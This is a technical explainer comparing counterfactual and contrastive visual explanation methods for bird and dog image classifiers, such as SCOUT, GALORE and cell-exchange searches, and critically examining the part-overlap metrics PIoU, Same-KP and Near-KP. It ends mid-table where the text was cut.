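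None of the steps checks what the exchanged cells show, so the search can swap different parts of the birds. In one example from Vandenhende and colleagues, it replaces a bird's wing with another bird's head. The simplest case is when $g$ only averages the cells and applies a linear classifier, because each cell then makes a fixed contribution to the margin, wherever it sits in the grid. Suppose the cardinal's crest contributes 4 in favour of cardinal and its bill 3, while the tanager's bill contributes 2 in favour of tanager and its crown 1. (These numbers are invented and leave out the division by the number of cells.) The table gives the shift towards tanager for each exchange.

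| | Tanager's bill goes in | Tanager's crown goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's crest comes out | 6 | 5 |
| Cardinal's bill comes out | 5 | 4 |

Replacing a crest with a bill shifts the margin most, even though the search could have exchanged crest for crown or bill for bill. The search removes the query cell that most favours cardinal and inserts the counter cell that most favours tanager. If the aim is to shift the margin, scoring 98 cells separately would therefore give the same answer as 2,401 trials for this kind of network. With two edits, the pairing of cells is also arbitrary, because exchanging crest for bill and bill for crown shifts the margin by 10, as does exchanging crest for crown and bill for bill.

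If the tanager is the query image instead, the first edit in this example uses the same pair of cells, because replacing the tanager's bill with the cardinal's crest shifts the margin by the same 6 in the other direction. The number of edits can still differ. If the cardinal photograph starts with a margin of 9 for cardinal, it needs two edits, whereas a tanager photograph with a margin of 5 for tanager needs only one.

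In general, even the first pair can change when the images swap roles. The search maximises the foil's probability, not the margin between the two classes, so when there are more than two classes, an edit can also score higher by lowering the scores of the others. Most of the networks in these experiments also have further layers after the cut, which make a cell's effect depend on its position and neighbours. One search produces both regions, but they need not show the same part.

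### Multiplying maps instead of searching

SCOUT avoids the search by computing a separate map for each photograph. At a given location, let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the attributions to the probabilities of classes A and B, and let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the largest values anywhere in those two maps. Let $c$ be the attribution to a confidence score, which measures how sure the classifier is about the image as a whole. Wang and Vasconcelos multiply three factors:

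$$D_{A,B} = a_A \, (M_B - a_B) \, c$$

The middle factor is the complement of B's map, so it is large where B's attribution is small. The product is high at locations that matter for A, matter little for B and support a confident decision. The region for "A rather than B" on the query image consists of every location where $D_{A,B}$ exceeds a threshold. Swapping the classes and repeating the procedure on the counter image gives $D_{B,A}$.

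The confidence map is there to narrow the result, because the single-class maps of two similar birds overlap so heavily. Wang and Vasconcelos tried three confidence scores:

- the highest class probability
- a certainty score, $1 + \frac{1}{\log C}\sum_y h_y \log h_y$ for $C$ classes with probabilities $h_y$, which is 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when all classes are equally likely
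- an "easiness" score from a second network, which trains alongside the classifier to predict how hard each image is.

The easiness score worked best at locating parts that distinguish the two species according to the dataset's annotations. Using it means part of the explanation comes from a network other than the one making the decision.

When the classifier's top class is A, the highest-probability score is A's probability, so the two have the same gradient. If both maps come from the same layer, $c$ equals $a_A$ and the formula becomes $a_A^2(M_B - a_B)$. The score then sharpens A's map by squaring it but adds no new information. Wang and Vasconcelos used this score when they compared SCOUT with the cell search, to keep the model sizes equal.

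SCOUT isn't antisymmetric. Take a location on one photograph with attributions of 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, and set both maxima and the confidence factor to 1. Then

$$D_{A,B} = 0.6 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.3 \qquad D_{B,A} = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.2$$

At a threshold of 0.15, both directions highlight this location, the first as a reason for A rather than B and the second as a reason for B rather than A. Comparing A with itself gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whereas an antisymmetric method would give zero.

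Subtracting one map from the other restores the change of sign, because the product $a_A a_B$ appears in both and cancels:

$$D_{A,B} - D_{B,A} = c\,(M_B\, a_A - M_A\, a_B)$$

The remainder is a weighted difference of the two single-class attributions, which is 0.1 in the example. The weights make each attribution relative to the peak of its own map. If A's map peaks at 1 and B's at 0.5, a location with an attribution of 0.4 to each class counts in favour of B, because 0.4 is close to B's peak but well below A's.

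SCOUT doesn't perform this subtraction because it applies each direction to a different photograph. Neither the map on the cardinal nor the map on the tanager uses anything from the other photograph. Wang and Vasconcelos write that the two regions are matched, but no term in the formula compares them, so any match has to come from the classifier and the attributions.

Swapping the two images must return the same pair of regions if the thresholds stay the same, because SCOUT computes the same two maps and presents them in the opposite order. This does not guarantee that the regions match. If SCOUT marked the cardinal's bill and the tanager's tail, it would mark the same mismatched parts after the swap.

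Independent maps are also much faster to compute. On VGG-16, Wang and Vasconcelos measured 26.51 images per second for SCOUT and 0.02 for the cell search. On ResNet-50, the speeds were 78.54 and 1.13. The size of the gap depends on the set-up. With a 14 × 14 grid on VGG-16, their cell search took about 50 seconds per image. Vandenhende and colleagues ran it in 0.81 seconds with a 7 × 7 grid and a different graphics card.

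### The 2023 framework

*A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) includes SCOUT in a larger family of methods called GALORE. Every GALORE explanation multiplies a function of the predicted class's map, a function of each other class's map and a function of the confidence map. The formula for "A rather than B" is unchanged, so swapping the images still returns the same two regions, and the method still doesn't require them to match.

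GALORE changes the maps that go into the formula by rescaling each one so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. This sets $M_A$ and $M_B$ to 1, so subtracting the two directions leaves $c(a_A - a_B)$ in rescaled values. It also prevents two negative attributions from multiplying to a positive score. As with the rescaled BiCAM maps, however, zero no longer means "no contribution". Wang and Vasconcelos also tried four more elaborate attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. All four did only slightly better than the plain gradient, and none was consistently the best.

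GALORE adds "deliberative" explanations, which mark regions where the classifier has trouble choosing between two classes. The formula multiplies $a_A$, $a_B$ and the attribution to one minus the confidence score, so it is symmetric in A and B. With plain gradients, rescaling turns the last factor into $1 - c$. At the location where $a_A = 0.6$ and $a_B = 0.5$, a confidence factor of $c = 0.5$ gives 0.15 for "A rather than B", 0.1 for "B rather than A" and 0.15 for ambiguity between them. The same location can therefore be marked both as evidence that separates the classes and as evidence that confuses them, and which labels it gets depends only on the thresholds.

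The framework also handles several foils at once by multiplying in the complement of each foil's map. In one example, the query image shows a scarlet tanager, and the foils are the summer tanager and the red-headed woodpecker. Each of the three photographs gets a map of what sets its class apart from the other two, and permuting the classes only permutes the maps.

Finally, GALORE gives each pair of regions a strength, the average map value inside the two regions. To compute it, Wang and Vasconcelos tune the two thresholds separately so that both regions have the same area. They note that equal areas suit photographs of objects about the same size. If one bird fills the frame and the other is far away, the same area might cover a bill in one photograph and a whole head in the other.

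### Requiring the exchanged cells to show the same part

Vandenhende and colleagues return to the cell search and add a preference for exchanging like with like. A second network, $u$, gives each cell a list of numbers, and cells that show the same part should get similar lists. The score for matching query cell $i$ with counter cell $j$ is

$$L_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u'_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(u_i \cdot u'_k / \tau)}$$

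where $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are the lists for the two cells and the sum runs over all the counter cells. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the score favours the closest match. At each step the search maximises $\log g_B + \lambda \log L_{ij}$, where $g_B$ is the foil's probability after the exchange and $\lambda$ is 0.4.

This is only a preference. An exchange with a match score of 0.01 can still win against one with a score of 0.5, but only if it makes the foil at least 4.8 times as probable as the other does, since $50^{0.4} \approx 4.8$.

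The classifier's own features are a poor choice for $u$ because they don't recognise parts well. A bird classifier learns to tell one kind of beak from another, but matching needs features that group all beaks together. Vandenhende and colleagues sorted cells into 50 clusters and labelled each cluster with its most common part. With the bird classifier's features, only 19.3% of cells contained the part on their cluster's label. With features from DeepCluster, a network trained without class labels, 54.9% did, so they chose this type of network for $u$.

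With one counter image, the preference for matching raised the average number of edits from 5.5 to 6.8, because some of the most effective exchanges involve different parts. To compensate, Vandenhende and colleagues let the search take cells from several photographs of the foil class, which lowered the average to 3.8. Wang and Vasconcelos cite Goyal's finding that a random counter image is good enough, whereas Vandenhende and colleagues argue that pose, scale and hidden parts limit what a single photograph can offer. The drop in edits supports the second view, at least for the cell search, although more candidates would help any search that looks for the largest effect.

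Using several images also made the search about ten times slower. To speed it up, the method first computes all the match scores, which is fast, and then runs $g$ only on the best-matched 10% of combinations. This cut the time from 10.82 to 1.15 seconds and barely changed the number of edits (3.9). The filter is stricter than the preference because it rules out any exchange outside the top 10%, however much that exchange would raise the foil's probability.

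The method imposes matching partly as a preference and partly as a filter. Vandenhende and colleagues stress that it stays faithful to the classifier because $u$ never affects the predictions for the edited grids. However, $u$ does influence which of many possible edits the viewer sees.

Requiring a match doesn't make the pair reversible, because the match score divides by a sum over counter cells only and so depends on which image is the query. Suppose the query bird's wing occupies one cell and the counter bird's wing occupies two equally similar cells, with no other cell resembling a wing. The query wing then has two equally good matches, which each score 0.5. If the images swap roles, each of the two wing cells has only one possible match, which scores 1. If the heads match perfectly in both directions, a wing exchange must raise the foil's probability 1.3 times as much as a head exchange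 to be selected in the first direction. In the second, it only has to raise the foil's probability more than a head exchange does.

With several counter images, reversing the question requires choosing one of them as the new query. The choice of classes in the experiments also depends on which class the query comes from. Vandenhende and colleagues use as the foil the class that the classifier most often confuses with the query's class, but the classifier may confuse the foil more often with a third class.

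### Keeping the search on the bird

Two cells can match very well and still have nothing to do with the bird, for instance if both show a branch. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, address this with WSAE-Net, which restricts the cell search to the object. They use Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, to make a mask $S$ of the bird in each photograph. On the query image only, they multiply the mask by an ordinary attribution map for the predicted class:

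$$M_{\text{sem}} = S_{\text{query}} \circ M_A$$

They convert the remaining values into weights that add up to 1 and keep the highest-weighted cells until their total reaches 0.5. On the counter images, they keep every cell inside the mask. They then select the 20% of combinations with the highest similarity and run the usual search on those, again with a similarity term in the objective.

These steps make the search much smaller. Suppose a bird fills 20 of the 49 cells in each photograph and 8 of the query's cells hold half the weight. With 20 counter images, the number Zhang, Yin and Lee used, an unrestricted search would try 48,020 combinations per edit. The masks and the ranking reduce this to 3,200, and the similarity filter reduces it further to 640.

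WSAE-Net's ranking is weak on contrastive questions because it uses only the map for the predicted class. It would rank the cardinal's red breast first, although the tanager shares it, and might omit a part that matters only in the comparison. Its printed similarity formula also uses the classifier's own features, which Vandenhende and colleagues had found unsuitable for matching parts.

As in the 2022 method, a similarity term and a filter impose the matching. The two images' roles are even more unequal here, since the query image gets a ranking and a mask, while the other gets only a mask. A low-ranked cell on the cardinal is excluded when the cardinal is the query image but can be matched when the tanager is, so swapping the images may return a different pair. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (also 2025), the images can't swap roles at all, because the method uses approximate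 Shapley values to compare a misclassified image with correctly classified reference images.

Zhang, Yin and Lee also tried ranking the cells of the counter images, so that both photographs were treated alike. The average number of edits fell from 3.2 to 2.8, but the exchanged cells showed the same part slightly less often, and the search succeeded for fewer query images (3,577, down from 4,407). Their explanation is that it's hard to find two cells that resemble each other and are each important for their own class. The strict filters probably account for some of the 830-image drop. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the cells a classifier relies on most in one species usually correspond to the ones it relies on most in the other.

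## How is the overlap between matched parts scored?

A viewer can often see whether two outlined regions show the same part of a bird, but comparing methods over thousands of photographs requires a numerical score. CUB-200 labels bird parts with points, so a region can count as containing a part if that part's point falls inside it. Part IoU (PIoU) uses these points to compare the lists of parts in two regions, while Same-KP and Near-KP use them to check pairs of exchanged grid cells.

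### Part IoU

With $K$ as the set of part names in the region on the query image and $K'$ as the set in the region on the counter image, the score that Wang and Vasconcelos use is

$$\text{PIoU} = \frac{|K \cap K'|}{|K \cup K'|}$$

Suppose the region on the cardinal contains the beak, throat and crown, and the region on the tanager contains the beak, throat, belly and tail. Two parts occur in both regions and five occur in at least one, so PIoU is 2/5, or 0.4. Regions with identical parts score 1, and regions with no parts in common score 0.

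Intersection over union (IoU) measures the pixel overlap between two regions in the same image. This makes no sense for two birds in different photographs and poses, so PIoU instead compares the names of the parts inside each region. A region's shape and area affect the score only by determining which labelled points fall inside it, so a thin strip through seven points contains seven parts.

Wang and Vasconcelos keep CUB-200's separate names for left and right parts, which can lower the score. If one region contains the beak, crown and left eye, and the other contains the beak, crown and right eye, PIoU is 2/4 = 0.5. Merging the left and right eyes into one part would raise it to 1.

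PIoU also does not measure which attribute of a part mattered. Wang and Vasconcelos show a green violetear, with a black, needle-shaped bill, beside an indigo bunting, with a grey, cone-shaped one. Suppose a classifier recognised the violetear by the shape of its bill and the bunting by the colour of its bill. If both regions contained only the bill, PIoU would be 1, although the two decisions depended on different properties.

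Vandenhende and colleagues test attributes separately. A detector predicts the three most likely parts in each exchanged cell. They then approximate the bird classifier's weights as a weighted sum of the weights of simple attribute classifiers, which recognise 77 properties such as "hooked beak" or "striped wing". This gives every attribute an importance in the original cell and another in its replacement. The method selects the attribute whose importance rises most, and the selection counts as correct if the annotations assign that attribute to one species and not the other. Vandenhende and colleagues note that subtracting the two importances makes sense only if both cells show the same part. The parts must therefore be matched before the attributes can be checked.

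### Which parts distinguish the two classes?

Two regions can agree on a part that doesn't distinguish the species at all. To judge each region by itself, Wang and Vasconcelos build a reference list of distinguishing parts from the attribute annotations:

1. For each species $c$ and part $k$, they compute a distribution $\phi_c^k$, which records how often each attribute of that part occurs in the species.
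2. For each pair of species, they compute how much the two distributions differ.
3. They rank all combinations of a part, a fact and a foil by this difference and keep the top 80%.

The measure of difference on CUB-200 is

$$\alpha^k_{a,b} = \exp\left\{\text{KL}(\phi_a^k \,\|\, \phi_b^k) + \text{KL}(\phi_b^k \,\|\, \phi_a^k)\right\}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose throats can only be black or white. If 90% of one species' throats are white and 90% of the other's are black, $\alpha$ is about 34. If the proportions of white are 60% and 50%, it is 1.04, barely above the 1 that identical distributions get. The exponential stretches the scale without changing the ranking. (The divergence becomes infinite if an attribute occurs in one species and never in the other, so a researcher has to replace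 the zeros with small positive values first.)

The 80% cutoff is lenient. With 200 species and 15 parts, there are 200 × 199 × 15 = 597,000 combinations, and keeping 80% of them leaves an average of 12 of the 15 parts for each comparison. For a randomly chosen foil, a region containing one random part would therefore have an 80% chance of being "correct". Wang and Vasconcelos justify the cutoff by saying that dissimilar parts dominate. Their later framework uses the remaining 20% as the reference for regions that confuse the classifier.

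All pairs of species share one ranking, so two similar sparrows should have fewer parts on their list than a sparrow and an albatross. Wang and Vasconcelos simulate a "beginner" user, who picks a foil at random, and an "advanced" user, who picks the class that a smaller network predicts, which is usually a similar one. The advanced user's questions should therefore be harder to answer correctly by luck.

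Precision is the share of a region's parts that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the region contains. Each score applies to one region at a time, so comparing the two regions requires PIoU.

On CUB-200 the list is the same in both directions, because $\alpha$ is the sum of the divergence from $a$ to $b$ and the divergence from $b$ to $a$. If the throat distinguishes a Laysan albatross from a sooty albatross, it also distinguishes the sooty from the Laysan. If a pair of regions contained exactly the listed parts on both photographs, its precision, recall and PIoU would all be 1.

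This symmetry can fail when there are several foils. For "why A rather than B or C?", Wang and Vasconcelos keep only the parts on which A differs from both. Suppose A has unusual wings, while B and C have identical ones. The wings are then kept for that question, but not for "why B rather than A or C?".

The printed formula for PIoU is ambiguous about whether to count every part in a region or only those on the reference list, because each part appears in it with a fact and a foil, as in the list's entries. In the worked example, if the belly were missing from the list, the first reading would still give 2/5, but the second would give 2/4. The average list for CUB-200 includes 12 of the 15 parts, so the difference there should usually be modest.

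### When the two classes contain different things

The ambiguity matters much more on ADE20K scenes, where Wang and Vasconcelos accept an object only if it occurs in A and never in B, so the two reference lists share no objects.

If PIoU counts only listed objects, no object can appear in both sets, so every pair of regions scores 0 unless neither region contains a listed object, in which case the formula gives 0/0. If PIoU counts all objects, a method can score above 0, but only by including objects that the rule treats as wrong answers.

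One of Wang and Vasconcelos's illustrations shows the problem. Their explanation for a promenade deck marks the floor, ceiling and sea, while the one for a bridge marks a tree, the river and the bridge. They present these as objects that distinguish the scenes. The two lists share no names, so PIoU is 0/6. If both regions also included some sky, which occurs in both kinds of scene, PIoU would rise to 1/7, or 0.14, although each explanation would be less precise.

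Both papers avoid this result in practice by scoring ADE20K differently. Because the dataset includes object outlines, Wang and Vasconcelos use ordinary IoU to compare each region with the outlines of the correct objects in the same image. Their PIoU curves cover only CUB-200, as do those in SCOUT. This choice is sensible, but it means the scene results measure whether each region is in the right place, not whether the two regions correspond. Neither paper's main text mentions the conflict or restricts PIoU to datasets with symmetric lists.

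The rule "never in B" is also unreliable. ADE20K has only about 16 images per category, as Wang and Vasconcelos point out. An object that occurs in a tenth of all B scenes would be absent from 16 random ones about 19% of the time ($0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$), so some objects will be on the list by accident.

CUB-200 avoids disjoint lists because its annotators used the same part names for every bird. A cardinal's crest is on its crown, and a tanager also has a crown, so the annotations can treat the crest as an attribute of a shared part. Scene annotators could do something similar. If they labeled both the sea and the river "water", the deck and the bridge would share one name out of five and score 0.2. Whether two explanations can match therefore depends partly on how the annotators defined the parts.

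### Same-KP and Near-KP

Methods that exchange cells produce matched pairs, so a researcher can check each pair directly. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of check, using CUB-200's labelled points (keypoints) and bird outlines. Vandenhende and colleagues follow the same procedure, assigning each keypoint to the grid cell it falls in.

Same-KP is the percentage of exchanges in which the two cells contain the same part. Zhang, Yin and Lee define Near-KP as the percentage in which both cells contain a keypoint, whether or not it is the same one. Vandenhende and colleagues say only that Near-KP measures whether the regions contain keypoints, which could mean counting each cell separately. The two readings can give quite different numbers. If 70% of the cells in each photograph contained a keypoint, and the two cells in an exchange were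 independent, counting cells separately would give 70%, while counting only exchanges where both cells contain a keypoint would give 49%.

Vandenhende and colleagues use Near-KP as a proxy for how often the method picks cells that explain the difference between the classes. It's a looser test than Wang and Vasconcelos's precision because it ignores attributes. Matching a cell on the cardinal's breast with one on the tanager's would count as a success even if both breasts were the same red.

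Researchers compute both scores either for the first exchange alone or for all exchanges up to the change of class. The two methods aren't interchangeable, because the search starts with the exchange it ranks highest and may need less suitable ones to change the class.

Same-KP stays low even when the pictures look well matched, and Vandenhende and colleagues give two reasons. First, a keypoint near the border between two cells belongs to only one of them, so choosing the neighbouring cell counts as a miss. Second, a keypoint marks roughly the centre of a part, so a wing can fill two cells while only one contains its keypoint.

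To see how much the second problem could matter, suppose a method always exchanges wing for wing, each wing fills two cells, and the method is equally likely to pick either cell. Both chosen cells would contain the wing's keypoint only one time in four, so Same-KP would be 25% for a method that never mismatched a part, unless the cells happened to share some other keypoint. A bill usually fits inside one cell, so the same method could score close to 100% on bills. Same-KP therefore favours methods that exchange small parts.

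An experiment by Vandenhende and colleagues is consistent with a low ceiling on Same-KP. With one counter image per query, they used a network trained on the keypoints themselves to judge which cells matched, and Same-KP was still 22.2%. The labels can't explain the whole shortfall, though, because the search favors matching cells but sometimes selects others.

Going by its definition, Near-KP only partly avoids these problems, though Vandenhende and colleagues say it doesn't suffer from them. It is less strict because any keypoint in the cell counts, but a cell showing the outer half of a wing may contain no keypoint, in which case it fails Near-KP too.

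If both metrics use the same part names, Same-KP is never lower than PIoU on the same pairs of cells. For example, if one cell contains the beak, forehead and crown and the other contains the beak and throat, Same-KP counts the exchange as a full success because both cells contain the beak, while PIoU gives it 1/4. The part names also differ, because Vandenhende and colleagues merge left and right parts, which reduces the 15 keypoints to 12 names.

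### What would unrelated regions score?

A PIoU of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what PIoU two unrelated regions would have. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

If two regions each contain one part, drawn independently from 15 equally likely parts, they have a 1 in 15 chance of containing the same one, so the average PIoU is about 0.07. Two regions that each contain all 15 parts always score 1, even if both cover the whole photograph.

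Between these extremes, suppose each region contains $m$ parts out of $n$, chosen at random and independently. The average PIoU is

$$\sum_{j} \frac{\binom{m}{j}\binom{n-m}{m-j}}{\binom{n}{m}} \cdot \frac{j}{2m-j}$$

The first factor is the probability that the regions have exactly $j$ parts in common, and the second is their PIoU in that case. With 15 parts, this gives:

| Parts in each region | Average PIoU by chance |
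|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 1.00 |

In the worked example, the regions contained three and four parts, so a PIoU of 0.4 is well above the chance level of about 0.15. The same PIoU would be unimpressive for regions with eight parts each and below chance for regions with ten.

Neighbouring parts tend to fall in the same region, so real regions don't contain random collections of parts. Seven of the 15 keypoints (the beak, forehead, crown, nape, throat and both eyes) are on or next to the head. If every region covered either these seven or the other eight, with equal probability, half of all pairs of regions would match perfectly and half would have nothing in common, for an average score of 0.5. Random collections of seven parts would average 0.32, and random collections of eight would average 0.37.

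A preference for heads raises the chance level further. If each region independently covered the head group 80% of the time, the average would be $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A method could reach that score by highlighting heads in most photographs, without comparing the two species. The effect is weaker for regions with a single keypoint. If 80% of them fell on any of the seven head points, chance agreement would rise from 0.07 to about 0.10.

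The chance level for Same-KP is slightly different because some keypoint names are merged. If each cell contains one keypoint and all 15 are equally likely, nine names have a probability of 1/15 each, while eye, leg and wing have 2/15 each. Two unrelated cells then agree with probability $9 \times (1/15)^2 + 3 \times (2/15)^2 \approx 0.09$. Cells with several keypoints would agree more often, and cells with none would never agree.

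A researcher could estimate the chance score without any of these assumptions by shuffling the pairs. The region from one cardinal photograph could be scored against regions from comparisons that involve neither cardinals nor tanagers. Any general preference for heads would raise the shuffled score too, so only the original pair's increase over that score would be evidence that its two regions correspond because of the classes involved.

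### Why region size matters

Wang and Vasconcelos say that comparing methods is fair as long as their regions are the same size. As the table shows, this condition is necessary because a method can raise its PIoU by lowering the threshold on its heat maps, which makes its regions larger, so they contain more parts. On CUB-200, PIoU rises as SCOUT's regions grow, and some of that rise would occur even if the regions were unrelated.

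The condition also limits comparisons between networks. When Wang and Vasconcelos compare SCOUT with the cell search, each region has the area of one grid cell, which is about 0.5% of the image on VGG-16 (14 × 14 grid) and about 2% on ResNet-50 (7 × 7 grid). A higher PIoU on ResNet-50 might therefore be due only to its regions being four times as large. Vandenhende and colleagues use a 7 × 7 grid for both networks and cut SCOUT's heat maps down to the area of one cell, so all the methods they compare have regions of equal size.

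Regions of equal area can still have different chance levels, because the chance level depends on how many parts a region contains. A region on the head may contain six keypoints, while a region of the same area on the wing contains only one. If two methods select equally large regions, the one that selects heads more often will usually have the higher chance level. Reporting the average number of parts per region alongside PIoU would show this difference.

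Unequal numbers of parts within a pair limit the score. When the two birds differ in size, regions of equal area might contain six head parts on one and only the bill on the other, so PIoU can't exceed 1/6. Hidden parts also limit the score, because a part hidden in one photograph can't be on both lists.

### Regions that contain no labelled part

Many small regions may contain no keypoints. If only one region of a pair is empty, PIoU is 0. If both are empty, the formula gives 0/0, and the definition doesn't cover this case. A researcher could count such pairs as 0, count them as 1 because the two lists are identical, or leave them out.

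The treatment of pairs in which both regions are empty can change the average PIoU a lot. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs are empty in this way, and the scores of the other 60 add up to 15. The average is 0.15 if the empty pairs count as 0, 0.25 if the researcher leaves them out, and 0.55 if they count as 1. If PIoU counts only parts on the reference list, more pairs will be empty.

Empty pairs are likely to be common at the smallest sizes. Fifteen keypoints can occupy at most 15 of the 196 cells in a 14 × 14 grid, so two cells picked at random would both be empty at least 85% of the time. On a 7 × 7 grid the figure is at least 48%. Explanations that concentrate on the bird will produce fewer empty pairs than random cells, but a bird's back or wing can fill several cells that contain no keypoint.

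Same-KP handles this more simply by counting every exchange without a shared keypoint as a miss. It therefore doesn't distinguish exchanges of different parts from exchanges that the annotations can't judge. If Near-KP requires a keypoint in both cells, dividing Same-KP by Near-KP gives the share of judgeable exchanges in which the cells showed the same part. For example, a Same-KP of 30% and a Near-KP of 60% give a share of 50%.

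## What overlap has been measured?

When researchers pair small regions across two photographs, the regions usually don't share a labelled part. In the 2020 SCOUT experiments, the average PIoU for regions of one grid cell was between 0.09 and 0.18. Later studies measured Same-KP and found that both exchanged cells contained the same part in 3% to 51% of cases. The higher scores come from methods that favour exchanges between similar-looking cells.

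### SCOUT against the cell search, 2020

Wang and Vasconcelos compared SCOUT with the cell search by Goyal and colleagues on CUB-200. They either picked the foil at random or, to get a similar species, used the class predicted by AlexNet, a weaker network. Every region had the area of one grid cell.

| Network | Region, share of image | Foil | PIoU, cell search | PIoU, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
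| VGG-16 | 0.5% | Random | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VGG-16 | 0.5% | Similar | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | Random | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | Similar | 0.15 | 0.15 |

SCOUT had a large lead in PIoU only on VGG-16 with similar foils. On ResNet-50 its PIoU was lower or equal, although Wang and Vasconcelos describe it as higher in their commentary.

The recall scores suggest that many of these regions contained no labelled part. With VGG-16 and random foils, the cell search had a recall of 0.02, so an average region contained 2% of the parts on the reference list. That list averages 12 parts for a random foil, so each region contained about a quarter of a part on average. At least roughly three-quarters of the regions must therefore have contained no listed part. SCOUT's recall of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.6 of a part per region. The PIoU averages could depend heavily on how empty regions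 are treated, which the definition doesn't specify.

Precision with random foils was 0.76 to 0.77 for the cell search and 0.81 to 0.84 for SCOUT, all close to the 0.80 that randomly chosen parts would get. With similar foils, precision fell to between 0.56 and 0.64.

PIoU rose to about 0.5 when SCOUT's regions covered 10% of the image on VGG-16 or 20% on ResNet-50. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that regions of this size match semantically. However, unrelated regions also share more parts as they grow.

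In 2023, Wang and Vasconcelos repeated the comparison with GALORE, SCOUT's successor, and added CounteRGAN, which generates an altered image instead of taking regions from a real one. To get regions of the right size, they kept only the strongest changes CounteRGAN made. They reported that the ranking did not change and that GALORE did best on almost all metrics, with a large PIoU advantage on VGG-16 with similar foils. PIoU was still low for every method at one cell, and GALORE's again reached 0.5 at 10% and 20% of the image.

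### Birds and dogs, 2022

Vandenhende and colleagues tested SCOUT, the cell search and their own method, called the "matched search" below because it favours exchanges between similar cells. They used three datasets:

- CUB-200
- the birds in iNaturalist-2021, with 1,486 species and more difficult scenes, for which they hired people to mark the parts in 2,060 photographs
- Stanford Dogs, with 120 breeds and 24 labelled parts.

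The foils were the classes the classifier confused most often, and every region was one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, about 2% of the image. Each entry below gives Same-KP, then Near-KP, as percentages. SCOUT has no scores for the full sequence of exchanges because it produces only one pair of regions.

| Dataset | Network | SCOUT, one region | Cell search, first exchange | Matched search, first exchange | Cell search, all exchanges | Matched search, all exchanges |
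|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | VGG-16 | 18.1 / 68.1 | 17.2 / 67.8 | 39.6 / 73.5 | 8.3 / 54.6 | 35.3 / 68.5 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 4.4 / 43.0 | 11.5 / 61.4 | 36.1 / 71.7 | 6.8 / 50.9 | 30.2 / 60.3 |
| iNaturalist birds | VGG-16 | 23.1 / 74.3 | 29.4 / 78.3 | 51.0 / 83.6 | 11.5 / 55.2 | 36.9 / 70.4 |
| iNaturalist birds | ResNet-50 | 8.8 / 53.9 | 17.1 / 70.5 | 33.3 / 79.2 | 10.4 / 56.3 | 32.1 / 70.9 |
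| Stanford Dogs | VGG-16 | 5.5 / 41.7 | 6.8 / 42.6 | 23.5 / 49.8 | 3.7 / 35.7 | 16.4 / 37.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-50 | 3.1 / 35.3 | 6.4 / 42.7 | 22.6 / 51.2 | 3.6 / 34.9 | 16.7 / 37.2 |

SCOUT's advantage from 2020 mostly disappears here. Its Same-KP is lower than the cell search's in five of the six rows, and on ResNet-50 it is about half as high or less. The metric and grid differ from those used in 2020, but SCOUT did not lead on ResNet-50 then either.

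Later exchanges match less well than the first. With VGG-16, the cell search's Same-KP score over all exchanges is roughly half its score on the first exchange. The matched search's score drops by only about four points on CUB-200 with VGG-16, but by 14 on iNaturalist.

The low scores for dogs are mostly due to cells without keypoints. For the matched search on VGG-16, over all exchanges, Same-KP divided by Near-KP is 52% on both bird datasets and 44% on dogs, a much smaller gap than the one between 35.3% and 16.4%. (This ratio is the share of matches among judgeable exchanges only if Near-KP requires a keypoint in both cells.)

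Empty cells usually still lie on the bird. In their supplement, Vandenhende and colleagues used CUB-200's outlines to check how often the chosen cells lay on the bird. The figure was 94.2% for the cell search and 99.1% for the matched search, compared with Near-KP scores of 54.6% and 68.5%.

### What raised Same-KP

The comparison above favours the matched search in one respect, because it could use several counter images while the other two methods had one each. Using VGG-16 on CUB-200, Vandenhende and colleagues separated the effect of the extra images from that of the search method, scoring all exchanges.

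| Version | Same-KP | Near-KP |
|---|---|---|
| Cell search, one counter image | 8.3 | 54.6 |
| With the preference for similar cells | 22.0 | 52.1 |
| With several counter images | 13.8 | 65.6 |
| With both | 36.0 | 69.2 |
| With both, trying only the best-matched 10% of combinations | 35.3 | 68.5 |

With one counter image, the preference for similar cells adds 13.7 points to Same-KP, about half of the full method's gain. Using several counter images without the preference adds 5.5 points. Combining the two adds more than the sum of their separate gains, probably because a larger collection is more likely to include a bird whose wing or head looks like the query's and also shifts the prediction. The paper reports total gains of 23.7 and 23.0 points for the last two versions, but the gains calculated from its scores are 27.7 and 27.0.

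Most of the benefit depends on using an outside network to identify similar cells. When Vandenhende and colleagues used the bird classifier's own features instead, Same-KP with one counter image was only 10.1%. It was 19.3% with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and 18.1% (MoCo), 22.1% (SwAV) and 22.0% (DeepCluster, the one they adopted) with networks trained without labels. The best of these was close to the 22.2% from the network trained on the part labels.

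In the supplement, Vandenhende and colleagues tested a stricter rule, sorting cells into clusters and allowing exchanges only within a cluster. The results were worse. Same-KP fell from 22.0% to 13.3%, Near-KP fell from 52.1% to 40.1%, and the average number of exchanges per explanation rose from 6.8 to 9.3. The clusters are imperfect, so the rule excludes some good matches while still allowing bad ones.

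The share of combinations that the search tries matters less. As it rises from 1% to 100%, Same-KP increases only from 34.1% to 36.0%, while Near-KP increases from 61.2% to 69.2%. Most of the change comes before 10%, the setting used in the paper.

| Combinations tried | Same-KP | Near-KP | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
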